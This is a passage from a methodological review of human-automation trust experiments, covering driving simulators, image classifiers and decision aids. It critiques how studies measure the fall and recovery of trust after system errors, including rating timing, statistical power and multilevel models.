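The schema may still describe some individuals. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that researchers split it into two attitudes, high expectations of automation and the all-or-none belief that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. The two were only weakly related, and only the all-or-none belief predicted how far trust fell after an error. Averages for a human group and a machine group can't show these individual differences. Researchers would need to measure the belief before the first phase and test whether it predicts a larger fall in trust for a machine than for a human.

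## When the error comes: driving simulator experiments

An error near the start of an experiment could do more damage to trust because people have seen little good performance to weigh against it. Pareek and colleagues put the mistake in their accurate blocks at trial 7 for this reason. But an error near the end could also do more damage, because it is still fresh when people give their final rating. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, compared early and late failures in a driving simulator with 40 people. Trust fell by about a third in both cases. Other experiments have found that timing matters, but they don't agree on which errors are worse.

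### Three drives on the same motorway

The simulated car had conditional driving automation, which steers and controls speed for stretches of a journey. Drivers may do something else in the meantime but must take over when necessary. Participants could watch YouTube on a tablet, and the researchers told them they were still responsible for safety.

Each participant completed three drives of about 15 minutes along the same 33 km of motorway. In the first, the weather was sunny and the automation worked well. In the second, rain was heavy, visibility was poor, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. Participants believed that half their pay depended on how the second drive went, but they all received the full amount.

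The automation failed twice in the third drive, each time swerving into the next lane for about 20 seconds. The failures came early for 20 drivers, after 4.3 and 9.4 km, and late for the other 20, after 21.6 and 26.7 km. Phase was therefore a within-subject factor in this drive, and failure timing was a between-subject factor.

A voice over the intercom asked drivers eight times per drive, "How much do you trust the system at the moment?" They answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The question came 10 and 90 seconds after events such as a swerve. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how much of the time drivers looked at the video rather than the road, and the simulator counted how often they switched the automation off.

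All three measures changed between the first two drives (p < .001 for each):

| Measure | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

The high-risk drive always came second, but Ebinger and colleagues point out that trust usually grows with use, so the order should have worked against this result. The car also drove worse in the high-risk drive, which is a bigger problem because drivers may have been reacting to the slight swerves more than to the rain or the money.

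### What the failures did to trust and gaze

Ebinger and colleagues tracked trust and gaze in the early-failure group, which had most of the drive left for trust to recover. Trust fell significantly after the first failure. Ten seconds after the second failure ended, it was already rising significantly, and it kept rising until the sixth rating.

That rise was oddly fast. The researchers compared each rating with the one before it, and according to their schedule, the previous rating came 90 seconds after the first failure. Trust therefore seems to have been higher just after the second swerve than just before it. Perhaps drivers had learned from the first swerve that the car would return to its lane.

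Drivers watched the road more after the first failure and then went back to the video. The paper's abstract and results section both report this increase in monitoring, but its conclusion mistakenly reports a decrease.

Ebinger and colleagues conclude that trust took longer to recover than to fall, while monitoring rose and fell equally fast. The two measures are hard to compare on this point because the gaze data are averaged over each minute. A swerve lasted only 20 seconds, so a quick change in monitoring could look the same as a more gradual one.

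They also conclude that trust recovered fully. With 20 drivers, comparing the first and last ratings could reliably detect a remaining loss only if it was at least about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the drivers' individual changes. No group made the third drive without a failure, so the experiment can't show how far trust would otherwise have grown.

### A malfunction explained beforehand

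Two earlier simulator experiments at Ulm University, published online in 2019, included the missing control group. In the first, 31 people played Tetris while an automated car drove them along a motorway. Halfway through, the automation malfunctioned for 16 of them, and the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. The automation kept working for the other 15. The simulation paused after each overtaking manoeuvre so participants could rate their trust from 1 to 7.

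The second experiment, with 47 people, also varied what participants knew in advance. Half learned that light reflected from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. The table gives average trust ratings at the three points around the malfunction, or at the same points for people who didn't experience one.

| Group | Before | Just after | One manoeuvre later |
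|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| Experiment 1, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Experiment 2, not informed, no malfunction | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Experiment 2, not informed, malfunction | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Experiment 2, informed, no malfunction | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |
| Experiment 2, informed, malfunction | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

In the first experiment, trust fell by 0.63 points with a malfunction and by 0.11 without one, so the malfunction lowered trust by about 0.52 points. One manoeuvre later, trust was 0.05 points above its earlier level in the malfunction group and 0.16 above it in the control group, so the effect had shrunk to about 0.1 points. This narrowing gap between the groups is much better evidence of recovery than a return to the starting level.

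In the second experiment, the malfunction lowered trust by 0.47 points among people who hadn't been informed and by only 0.08 among those who had. The researchers concluded that information prevents the drop because it was significant only in the uninformed group. Kox and colleagues made the same faulty comparison between civilians and soldiers.

Adding each group's fall to its later rise gives a dip of 0.89 points without information and 0.24 with it. The two dips can be tested against each other directly if we assume that dips varied between people as much as in the first experiment. The difference of 0.65 then has a standard error of about 0.56 (p ≈ .26). With 11 and 12 people in the two groups, the experiment was too small to settle the question.

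Unlike the uninformed participants, the informed ones had also experienced a malfunction and an emergency stop during practice, and this alone may have removed the shock. But everyone in the first experiment had also practised a malfunction, without being told its cause, and their trust still fell when the real one came. The explanation is therefore the more likely reason, although this conclusion relies on comparing people across two experiments.

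Later work fits the idea that expectations matter. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) compared drivers who had received information suggesting a high or a low risk. The low-risk group had higher skin conductance during the errors and a higher heart rate in the last phase of the drive. The researchers interpret these signals as changes in trust, but they could equally be signs of fright, which doesn't necessarily mean that a driver thinks the car is unreliable.

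### Control against surprise

Researchers can control when a planned failure occurs, but it may not surprise participants, who are usually waiting for something to happen. Real failures are dangerous partly because people don't expect them.

Ebinger's drivers had good reason to expect a swerve because they had felt four slight ones in the previous drive. The early failures began at the same points on the road as the first two of those swerves, and a driver who remembered the route could have been ready for them. The late failures came at new points, so the two groups may have differed in surprise as well as in timing. The researchers told participants that each drive used a different version of the system, which may have reduced the problem.

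Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, went much further to make a failure unexpected. Their 45 participants drove the same city route five times over 9 to 13 days. The automation failed silently only once, about 19 minutes into the last drive. It did not respond to a 10 km/h sign and headed for a construction barrier, while the display still showed it as active.

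Even this failure may not have been a complete surprise. Among the 22 drivers whose system had worked perfectly until then, glances away from the road tended to get longer over the first four drives. In the fifth drive they were shorter again, even before the failure. Nkusi and colleagues suggest that participants knew it was their last session and expected something unusual. They didn't test the change statistically, but it is a reason not to always put the failure in the final session.

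With so much preparation, each person provides only one reaction and no recovery phase. Ebinger's design made the failures less surprising but collected several ratings after each one. Researchers could keep more of both the surprise and the repeated ratings by randomly assigning each person to one of several failure times and scheduling the ratings relative to the failure. People would still differ in how much good driving they had seen before the failure, but the researchers would know by how much.

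### What gaze and takeovers measure

Taking the wheel is the right response when the car swerves, but ten minutes later, when the car is driving perfectly, it is a sign that the driver relies on the automation too little. A total count of takeovers for the whole drive mixes the two. Ebinger and colleagues report takeovers only for the comparison between low and high risk, so their results don't show whether drivers used the automation less after it had failed.

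Takeovers also make the planned error differ between drivers, because a driver who grabs the wheel at the first sign of a swerve experiences a shorter swerve than one who waits. Drivers who then stay in manual control see less of the automation's good performance, which might restore their trust, as Lee and See suggested about operators of the pasteurisation plant.

In the 2023 simulator experiment *Under pressure*, drivers who did not take over after a failure reported more trust than those who did (p = .038 for a silent failure and p = .03 for one the car displayed). The drivers chose for themselves whether to take over. Trust may have kept some from intervening, but drivers may also have adjusted their ratings to match what they had just done.

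Researchers can record gaze continuously without asking drivers anything, but its meaning depends on the type of automation. Ebinger's drivers were allowed to look away, whereas Nkusi's had to watch the road at all times, so every long glance they took at the tablet was a lapse.

Nkusi's car also warned drivers who looked away for more than 5 seconds at a stretch or a total of 10 seconds in any 30. The share of time they spent looking away stayed at around 20% in every drive, perhaps because the warnings kept it from rising much. The length of single glances did change, which made it a more sensitive measure of attention.

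How drivers responded to the failure showed most clearly whether they relied on the car when they shouldn't have. Nkusi and colleagues compared the 22 drivers with 23 others whose automation had handed back control five times per drive, with a warning each time.

| Response to the silent failure | No earlier handovers | Earlier handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 of 22 | 15 of 23 |
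| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 of 22 | 4 of 23 |
| Collided | 2 of 22 | 1 of 23 |

Drivers who were used to handovers reacted sooner (p = .039) and trusted the system less. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that experiencing a system's limits keeps trust realistic. However, they ran the two groups as separate studies, one in spring and one in autumn, and did not assign people at random. The handover group already trusted the system less before the first drive (p = .017), so some of the difference in trust, and perhaps in reactions, may come from who took part.

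### Ten seconds or ten minutes after a failure

A driver who rates their trust in the car ten seconds after a swerve is still reacting to it and has seen almost nothing since. After ten minutes, the shock has worn off and the driver has watched the car behave well. The later rating measures only the loss of trust that remains, so it can be much higher even if the failure was just as harmful.

An invented example with the failure times from Ebinger's experiment shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose that the second failure costs 2 points of trust whenever it happens, and that half of the remaining loss disappears every two minutes. After t minutes, the loss is

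2 × 0.5^(t/2).

At a steady 130 km/h, the drive continues for about 10.6 minutes after the early failure and 2.6 minutes after the late one. Three ways of measuring the damage then give three different answers:

| Measure | Early failure | Late failure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss 10 seconds after the failure | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Loss at the end of the drive | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Average loss over the whole drive | 0.4 | 0.2 |

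A questionnaire at the end of the drive would make the late failure look far worse than the early one. Averaging trust over the whole drive would make the early failure look worse, because the drive ends before most of the trust lost after the late failure is counted. Only ratings taken at the same delay after each failure show that both did the same harm.

Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, had already warned that ratings taken after a run don't show what happened during it and can give too much weight to its beginning or end. Ebinger and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that measured trust differently and got opposite results. One used a questionnaire after the run and found late failures more damaging, while the other added up changes in trust during the run and found early failures more damaging. Ebinger and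 colleagues argue that the sum was also biased, because it left out much of the recovery from late failures.

Designers may care more about whether people still use a system the next day than about how they rate it immediately. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) argues that researchers should judge recovery by people's later choices as well as their immediate reactions. A car that talks pleasantly after a driving failure could win back acceptance before its driving has improved.

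### Why experiments on timing disagree

Ebinger and colleagues compared the early and late groups by the percentage of trust each driver lost from the rating before the failure to the one after it. They chose percentages because trust grows during a drive, so drivers have more to lose later. The average loss was 30.9% after an early failure and 34.6% after a late one (p = .629).

Percentage falls in a rating are hard to compare because the scale starts at 1 rather than 0. A fall from 6 to 4 and a fall from 3 to 2 are both 33%, but the first covers 40% of the distance to the bottom of the scale and the second covers 50%. Reporting the loss in points as well would show whether the result depends on using percentages.

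More importantly, the comparison was imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of trust 12 percentage points smaller after a late failure to one 19 points larger, which rules out a very large effect of timing but not a moderate one. With 20 drivers per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 21 points or more, which is two-thirds of the average loss.

For *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025), Freel, Pias and colleagues asked 364 people to imagine they were military operators or social media moderators and to check 14 images that an AI had classified. The AI made either no mistakes or one, which came on the first image, the last image or a random one in between. Every mistake was a false alarm, either serious or minor, about something harmless. Participants saw the right answer after each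 image and rated their trust once, at the end, on 12 items scored from 1 to 5.

| Type of mistake | First image | Random image | Last image | No mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Minor mistakes had practically no effect on trust, whenever they came. Serious ones lowered trust, and trust was lowest when the mistake came last. Freel and colleagues attribute this to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight.

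The evidence that a late mistake is worse than an early one is weaker than it looks. The 0.26-point gap between a serious mistake on the last image and one on the first has a standard error of about 0.14 (p ≈ .06, before any correction for multiple comparisons). The significant differences that Freel and colleagues list are all between a late, serious mistake in the military task and minor mistakes or no mistake, not between late and early serious mistakes. When they left out the groups that saw no mistake, the interaction between timing and severity was no longer significant (p = .08).

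The gap, if real, could reflect ordinary recovery of trust rather than a bias. People who saw the mistake first then watched the AI get 13 images right, while those who saw it last had no later evidence. One participant whose AI failed on the first image said their opinion of it went from bad to surprisingly good. If the first group had rated the AI right after its mistake, their ratings might have been just as low as the other group's.

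The delay before the rating can therefore explain why the two experiments got different results. Ebinger and colleagues measured how far trust fell at the time, while Freel and colleagues measured how much of the fall remained at the end. In the invented example, the same failure produces no difference on the first measure and a large one on the second.

Low statistical power could also explain the disagreement. A serious mistake lowered trust among Freel's participants by about 0.35 points when it came first and 0.61 points when it came last, compared with the average for people who saw no mistake. The later mistake therefore reduced trust 1.7 times as much. If timing had made the same proportional difference in the simulator, with losses of roughly 24% and 42%, Ebinger's experiment would have had only about a 60% chance of detecting it.

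The type of task and the number of errors explain less. In Freel's experiment, timing mattered only when the mistake was serious. A car swerving into another lane is surely a serious failure, so the simulator should have been a good place to find a timing effect. Ebinger's drivers saw two failures instead of one, and the time between them may affect trust, but the second failure can't have affected the drop in trust measured right after the first.

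The timing of the early error also differs between the studies. Freel's participants saw it on the first image, whereas Ebinger's early group had already completed a practice drive and spent half an hour with the automation. If first impressions are especially fragile, Ebinger's experiment was poorly suited to show it.

In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) measured trust and reliance while 208 participants judged 14 legal cases both before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors and recovered quickly, much as it did in the simulator. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

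Kahr and colleagues suggest that a good record makes people more tolerant of an occasional error. That would mean late errors do less harm, the opposite of Freel's conclusion. But the evidence is again one significant drop and one non-significant one. Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), also reports that familiarity made people more tolerant of errors, and adds that the resulting recovery of trust may not always be appropriate.

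Ebinger and colleagues could test both ideas with their existing data. They could compare the two groups' trust 90 seconds after the second failure to see whether trust recovers more slowly after a late failure when the delay is the same. They analyzed gaze after a failure only in the early group, and adding the late group would show whether drivers' reliance, like that of Kahr's participants, falls mainly when the error comes early.

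## Rating trust after every trial

Researchers who collect a trust rating after every trial don't have to decide when to ask for one. In a 2021 experiment by Yang and colleagues, 75 people each gave 40 ratings, which let the researchers measure how much each success or failure changed a person's trust. Laboratory participants needed only about nine minutes for the 40 trials.

### The size of each step

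Participants looked at 150 pictures and later had to pick the one they had seen from each pair of similar pictures. In each trial they made a first choice, saw which picture a decision aid recommended and made a final choice. They then learned whether the final choice was right and rated their trust in the aid on a slider from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

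Yang and colleagues analysed the trust adjustment, which is the change from one rating to the next:

trust adjustment after trial i = rating after trial i − rating after trial i − 1.

| First choice | Advice | Final choice | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
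| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice changed trust about three times as much as right advice when people's own choices were the same (4.2 versus 1.6 points, and 3.7 versus 1.2).

After wrong advice, the outcome of the trial also affected trust. People who had first chosen correctly lost 5.0 points of trust if they ended up wrong and 3.7 if they ended up right (p = .01). After right advice, the outcome made no significant difference, but trust rose more among people whose first choice had been wrong than among those whose first choice had been right (1.9 points against 1.2, p < .001). Wrong advice may have lowered trust more among people who had been right at first (5.0 against 4.2, p = .07).

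Yang and colleagues interpret the first result as outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. But a person whose first answer was right could end up wrong only by switching to the aid's answer. Being misled by the aid is a better reason to lose trust in it than bad luck. These people may also have trusted the aid more just before the trial and so had more trust to lose. Giving or withholding a bonus at random after each trial would test outcome bias more cleanly.

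The aid's reliability did not significantly affect the size of the trust adjustments, but average trust after the last trial was 56.6 in the 70% group, 73.8 in the 80% group and 81.6 in the 90% group. Both results can hold because a person's adjustments add up to their last rating minus their first, and a less reliable aid produces more downward adjustments.

### Do failures count for too much?

Researchers often call the larger steps after failures a negativity bias. However, a completely even-handed person would show them too. Suppose somebody's trust is T, and it moves 5% of the way towards 100 after each success and 5% of the way towards 0 after each failure:

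after a success: +0.05 × (100 − T)

after a failure: −0.05 × T.

At T = 80, a success adds 1 point and a failure subtracts 4, which is close to what Yang and colleagues found. The failure has more effect because it is further from what the person expected.

The final ratings fit this even-handed rule fairly well. Under it, trust moves towards the aid's actual reliability, so if the 70% and 90% groups had started equal, they would have ended no more than 20 points apart. The actual gap was 25 points. If every success had instead added the same amount and every failure had taken away the same amount, the gap would have been about 46 points. To show a bias, researchers would have to estimate the percentage separately for successes and failures and find that it is larger for failures. Ratings after every trial make this possible because T is known before each step.

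Pharmacists changed their trust ratings by much larger amounts in an experiment by Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*. Fifty licensed pharmacists checked whether the pills in a bottle matched a prescription, with help from a real image classifier. The classifier is normally right 98.5% of the time, but the researchers selected images on which it was right about 79% of the time. In one block of 100 trials, the AI's assessment was on the screen from the start of each trial, while in another it appeared only if the AI disagreed with the pharmacist's answer.

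Participants changed their trust ratings by an average of 2.98 points after a correct assessment and 15.80 after a wrong one. These changes shrank by about 0.40 points with each further error, which adds up to 8 points over the 21 errors in a block.

Trust fell most, by 18.1 points, when a pharmacist had correctly accepted a bottle and the AI then wrongly objected. It fell by 16.0 points when the same kind of error had been visible from the start, and by 10.8 when the pharmacist had made the error too. This fits the hint in Yang's results that a machine's mistake lowers trust more if the person was right. But the 10.8 figure comes only from trials in which pharmacists made a mistake, and Kim and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory.

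The ratio of about five to one between the steps is probably somewhat too high. In the block with the assessment on screen from the start, the published averages and counts add up to a fall of 71 points per pharmacist, which is hard to believe on a 100-point scale. The researchers removed adjustments more than three standard deviations from the mean, and 118 of the 4,950 possible adjustments in this block are missing. If these were rises averaging 30 points, they would cancel out the entire fall.

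A removal rule applied separately to successes and failures could easily have this effect, because large drops are common after errors but large rises are rare after successes. Errors would still have moved trust several times as far as successes, but an even-handed person whose trust had settled at 79 would also show a ratio of nearly four to one. Before interpreting any such ratio, it is worth checking that the adjustments in the analysis add up to the change in trust that people reported.

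### Two people with the same averages

Phase averages can hide very different reactions. In this invented series, the system makes one error, on trial 5.

| | Trials 1–4 | Trials 5–8 | Trials 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 35, 45, 55, 65 | 70, 70, 70, 70 |
| Person B | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 65, 55, 45, 35 | 55, 65, 75, 85 |
| Average for each person | 80 | 50 | 70 |

Person A lost 45 points at once and started to recover on the next trial. Person B lost only 15 points at first but kept losing trust while the system was working well. An analysis of phase means can't distinguish them. Averaging their ratings trial by trial also hides the difference, because the average is 50 on every trial from 5 to 8.

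A multilevel model solves this by fitting a separate line for each person while estimating the average line for everybody. For the ratings from the error onwards, it could be

trust(i, j) = (β₀ + u₀ⱼ) + (β₁ + u₁ⱼ) × tᵢ + e(i, j).

Here trust(i, j) is person j's rating on trial i, and tᵢ is the number of trials since the error. β₀ is average trust just after the error, and β₁ is the average change per trial. The random intercept u₀ⱼ is how far person j starts above or below the average, and the random slope u₁ⱼ is how much faster or slower than average that person's trust changes. The residual e(i, j) is the part of the rating that the line doesn't explain.

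For trials 5 to 8 in the example, β₀ is 50 and β₁ is 0. Person A's intercept is 15 points below average and their slope is 10 points per trial above average. Person B's intercept is 15 points above average and their slope is 10 points per trial below average. With more people, the model estimates how much individuals differ in their recovery and whether those who lose the most trust recover fastest. It can also include people who skipped some ratings or encountered the error at different times.

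To test an apology, researchers add two terms:

β₂ × apologyⱼ + β₃ × apologyⱼ × tᵢ,

where apologyⱼ is 1 for people who heard an apology and 0 for the others. β₃ is how many more points per trial trust regains with an apology. It answers the same question as the phase-by-group interaction but in terms of speed.

Leaving out the random slope can make a weak result look convincing. For example, if each group has 20 people who each give 10 ratings, and the standard deviation is 10 points for rating noise and 2 points per trial for individual recovery rates, the correct standard error of β₃ is about 0.72. A model with only random intercepts gives about 0.41. A difference of 1 point per trial would then appear significant (p ≈ .015), although the correct p-value is about .17.

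Kim and colleagues used only random intercepts in the pharmacist study, so their uncertainty intervals may be too narrow. The difference between successes and failures is surely large enough to remain with wider intervals. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, a 2018 study of mind wandering, included a random slope that let the effect of unreliable automation on trust vary from person to person. Trust also tends to recover quickly at first and then more slowly, so a curve will often fit better than a straight line.

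Some researchers instead sort people into types. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, the driving study that collected a trust rating at every intersection, divided 138 people into a "confident" group of 102 and a "skeptical" group of 36. The skeptical group started with less trust and lost it faster after an error. Using separate models for the two groups reduced the squared error in predicting trust by about 30%.

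That result doesn't prove that two kinds of people exist, because the researchers only compared solutions with two to six groups and so could not have found that people vary along a continuum. They also assigned people to groups using trust ratings from the whole drive, which a real car would not have when the drive begins, so some of the improvement came from using the same ratings that were being predicted.

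*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) distinguishes three types of trust dynamics, including "disbelievers," who were the least likely to follow an automated threat detector blindly. A model predicted people's type from their personal characteristics with 70% accuracy. The model may add little if one type is very common, since always guessing that type might be nearly as accurate.

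### When reliability changes gradually

Systems can fail gradually. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues varied the reliability of an aid that helped people decide whether an image contained more blue or more orange. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, in steps of ten percentage points. Participants rated their trust every ten trials.

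Trust fell as the aid got worse, but it also fell in the group whose aid was improving. In a second experiment, the aid improved from 70% to 100%, and trust rose. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to win back after a poor start and that people should begin using automation only once it is reliable enough.

General drift in trust, for instance from boredom over 300 trials, could also explain the first experiment. If trust fell by, say, 20 points in the worsening group and 5 in the improving one, the results would fit a drift of −12.5 points in both groups, with the change in reliability lowering trust by 7.5 points in the first and raising it by 7.5 in the second. A group with constant reliability would show how large the drift was.

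The aid's improvement was also hard to see, because participants never learned the right answers. They could judge the aid mainly by how often it agreed with them. If a person is right with probability q and the aid with probability a, and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability

q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − a).

Somebody who is right 70% of the time will agree with the aid on 50% of trials if the aid performs at chance, and on 70% if it is always right. Agreement stays at 50% for somebody who is guessing, however accurate the aid is. This could be why reliability influenced trust more when people were more confident in their own ability.

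Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the first experiment with 80 people who answered both before and after seeing the advice. They measured dependence as the share of disagreements in which a person switched to the aid's answer. Trust stayed flat in both groups, with no significant interaction between group and block (p = .74). Dependence followed reliability (p < .001 for the interaction), rising by about 2 percentage points per block in the improving group and falling by about 3 in the worsening one, though neither slope was significant by itself.

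Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. That may be true, but their measure of dependence can change even when people's behaviour doesn't. A more reliable aid disagrees mostly with people's wrong answers, which they are probably less sure of and readier to give up.

Suppose a person's first answer is right on 70% of trials. When the aid disagrees, the person switches 60% of the time if the first answer was wrong and 30% of the time if it was right. With an aid that is right half the time, 100 trials produce 15 disagreements over wrong first answers and 35 over right ones, so the person switches in 19.5 of 50 cases, or 39%. With a perfect aid, all 30 disagreements are over wrong first answers, and the person switches in 60%. Dependence rises by 21 percentage points even though the person treats the advice the same way. Schemmer and colleagues' two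 rates, which separate switches to correct advice from switches to wrong advice, would avoid this problem, and Holland's data should be enough to calculate them.

### Mistaking the cases for the phase

Trust can also appear to change between phases because the tasks differ. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) randomly assigned 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, to one of two series of 21 fictional patients. In each series, an AI gave 10 correct and 11 deliberately wrong recommendations. The clinicians accepted or rejected each one and rated their trust from 1 to 7 before learning whether it was right.

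In series A, trust fell by 0.056 points per case, or about 1.1 points from the first case to the last. In series B, it did not fall (+0.004 per case). If the researchers had used only one series, they might have concluded that repeated errors reduce trust (series A) or that trust holds steady (series B).

It is impossible to tell which difference between the two series mattered. They contained different patients, and the order of correct and wrong recommendations differed after the eighth case. Only series B had a time limit, which was 45 seconds per case. By chance, 25 of the 34 clinicians in series B had more than ten years of experience, compared with 13 of 34 in series A. Choudhury and colleagues rightly avoid attributing the difference in results to the time limit.

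Clinicians rated their trust about 0.47 points lower for cases they found harder, after adjustment for other factors. If one phase had only hard cases and another had only easy ones, trust would seem to change by about half a point even if nobody's view of the AI had changed. By comparison, wrong recommendations lowered trust by 0.77 points. Clinicians still accepted half of the wrong recommendations, so lower trust did not reliably protect them from bad advice.

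Choudhury and colleagues included a random intercept for each case as well as for each person. This adds a term wₖ to the equation above for how much case k raises or lowers everyone's trust. The term makes the uncertainty more realistic, because a position effect estimated from 1,428 ratings across only 42 cases is less certain than it would be if the ratings were independent. But it can't separate a case's effect from the effect of its position when everyone in a series sees that case at the same point.

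Counterbalancing the cases can. Researchers divide them into three sets of similar difficulty and rotate the sets:

| List | Pre-violation | Post-violation | Post-recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A | Set B | Set C |
| 2 | Set B | Set C | Set A |
| 3 | Set C | Set A | Set B |

Each set then appears once in every phase. Any case that might accompany an injected error needs both a correct and a wrong recommendation. Within each treatment group, the same number of people should receive each list. Randomising the order within a set removes the remaining link between a case and its position.

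Showing cases in a fixed order weakens a claim that trust fell or recovered more than it weakens a test of an apology. When the groups with and without the apology see the same cases in the same order, differences between cases usually cancel out in the comparison.

### A faulty assistant over seven days

The earlier experiments in this section either gathered all their ratings within hours or didn't examine how trust changed overnight. In *Trust Development and Explainability*, Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024) followed 171 people over seven working days. Each day participants studied a text, took a quiz on it and rated their trust in an assistant called PLANT, which recommended the parts worth learning. The researchers had secretly prepared these recommendations. Participants earned €35 for finishing and €0.50 for each correct answer, so a bad recommendation could cost them a little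 money.

On day 4, PLANT recommended the wrong parts of the text to about half the participants. From the start, some of these people could read explanations of how PLANT worked, and after the error they received a notice that one of its language models had malfunctioned and that the problem was solved. The others received no explanations. Participants rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

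| Group | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error, explanations | 89.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| No error, no explanations | 86.6 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| Error, explanations | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Error, no explanations | 84.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |

One day after the error, the group with explanations had regained its earlier level of trust. The group without them had regained a little under half of the trust it had lost.

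Zafari and colleagues' data support their hypothesis about explanations better than they claim. They predicted that trust would rise more with an explanation, and in the two groups that saw an error, it rose by 11.4 points with explanations and by 3.9 without them. This interaction of 7.5 points was significant (p ≈ .025), with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 14 points. They report that the hypothesis was not supported because the two groups did not differ significantly on day 5 (p = .19), but that test compares trust on one day rather than how much it had risen. The group with explanations had fallen slightly lower, so regression to the mean may account for a little of its larger rise.

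The experiment also confounds the error with the text. According to the published order of texts, the faulty recommendation came with the fourth text, but participants who saw no error read the correct version of that text sixth, so the groups studied different texts on day 4. This probably didn't matter much, since trust in the groups without an error changed by less than 1.5 points between days 3 and 5.

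A single session can't show whether trust returns by the next day, when the annoyance has passed and people have a new task, or whether they come back. Only 13 of 75 participants finished Zafari's pilot study, which had one quiz a week for seven weeks. The researchers then shortened the study to seven days and paid for performance instead of holding a lottery, and 171 of 205 finished.

If people who lose trust are more likely to quit, average trust will rise because their ratings are no longer counted. The main study shows no obvious sign of this, since 82 people finished in the groups with an error and 89 in the groups without one. But participants had to finish to receive their €35, a reason to stay that ordinary users of a faulty assistant don't have. Participants could always read the full text instead of PLANT's selection, so counting how often they did so each day would have shown whether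 they still relied on PLANT.
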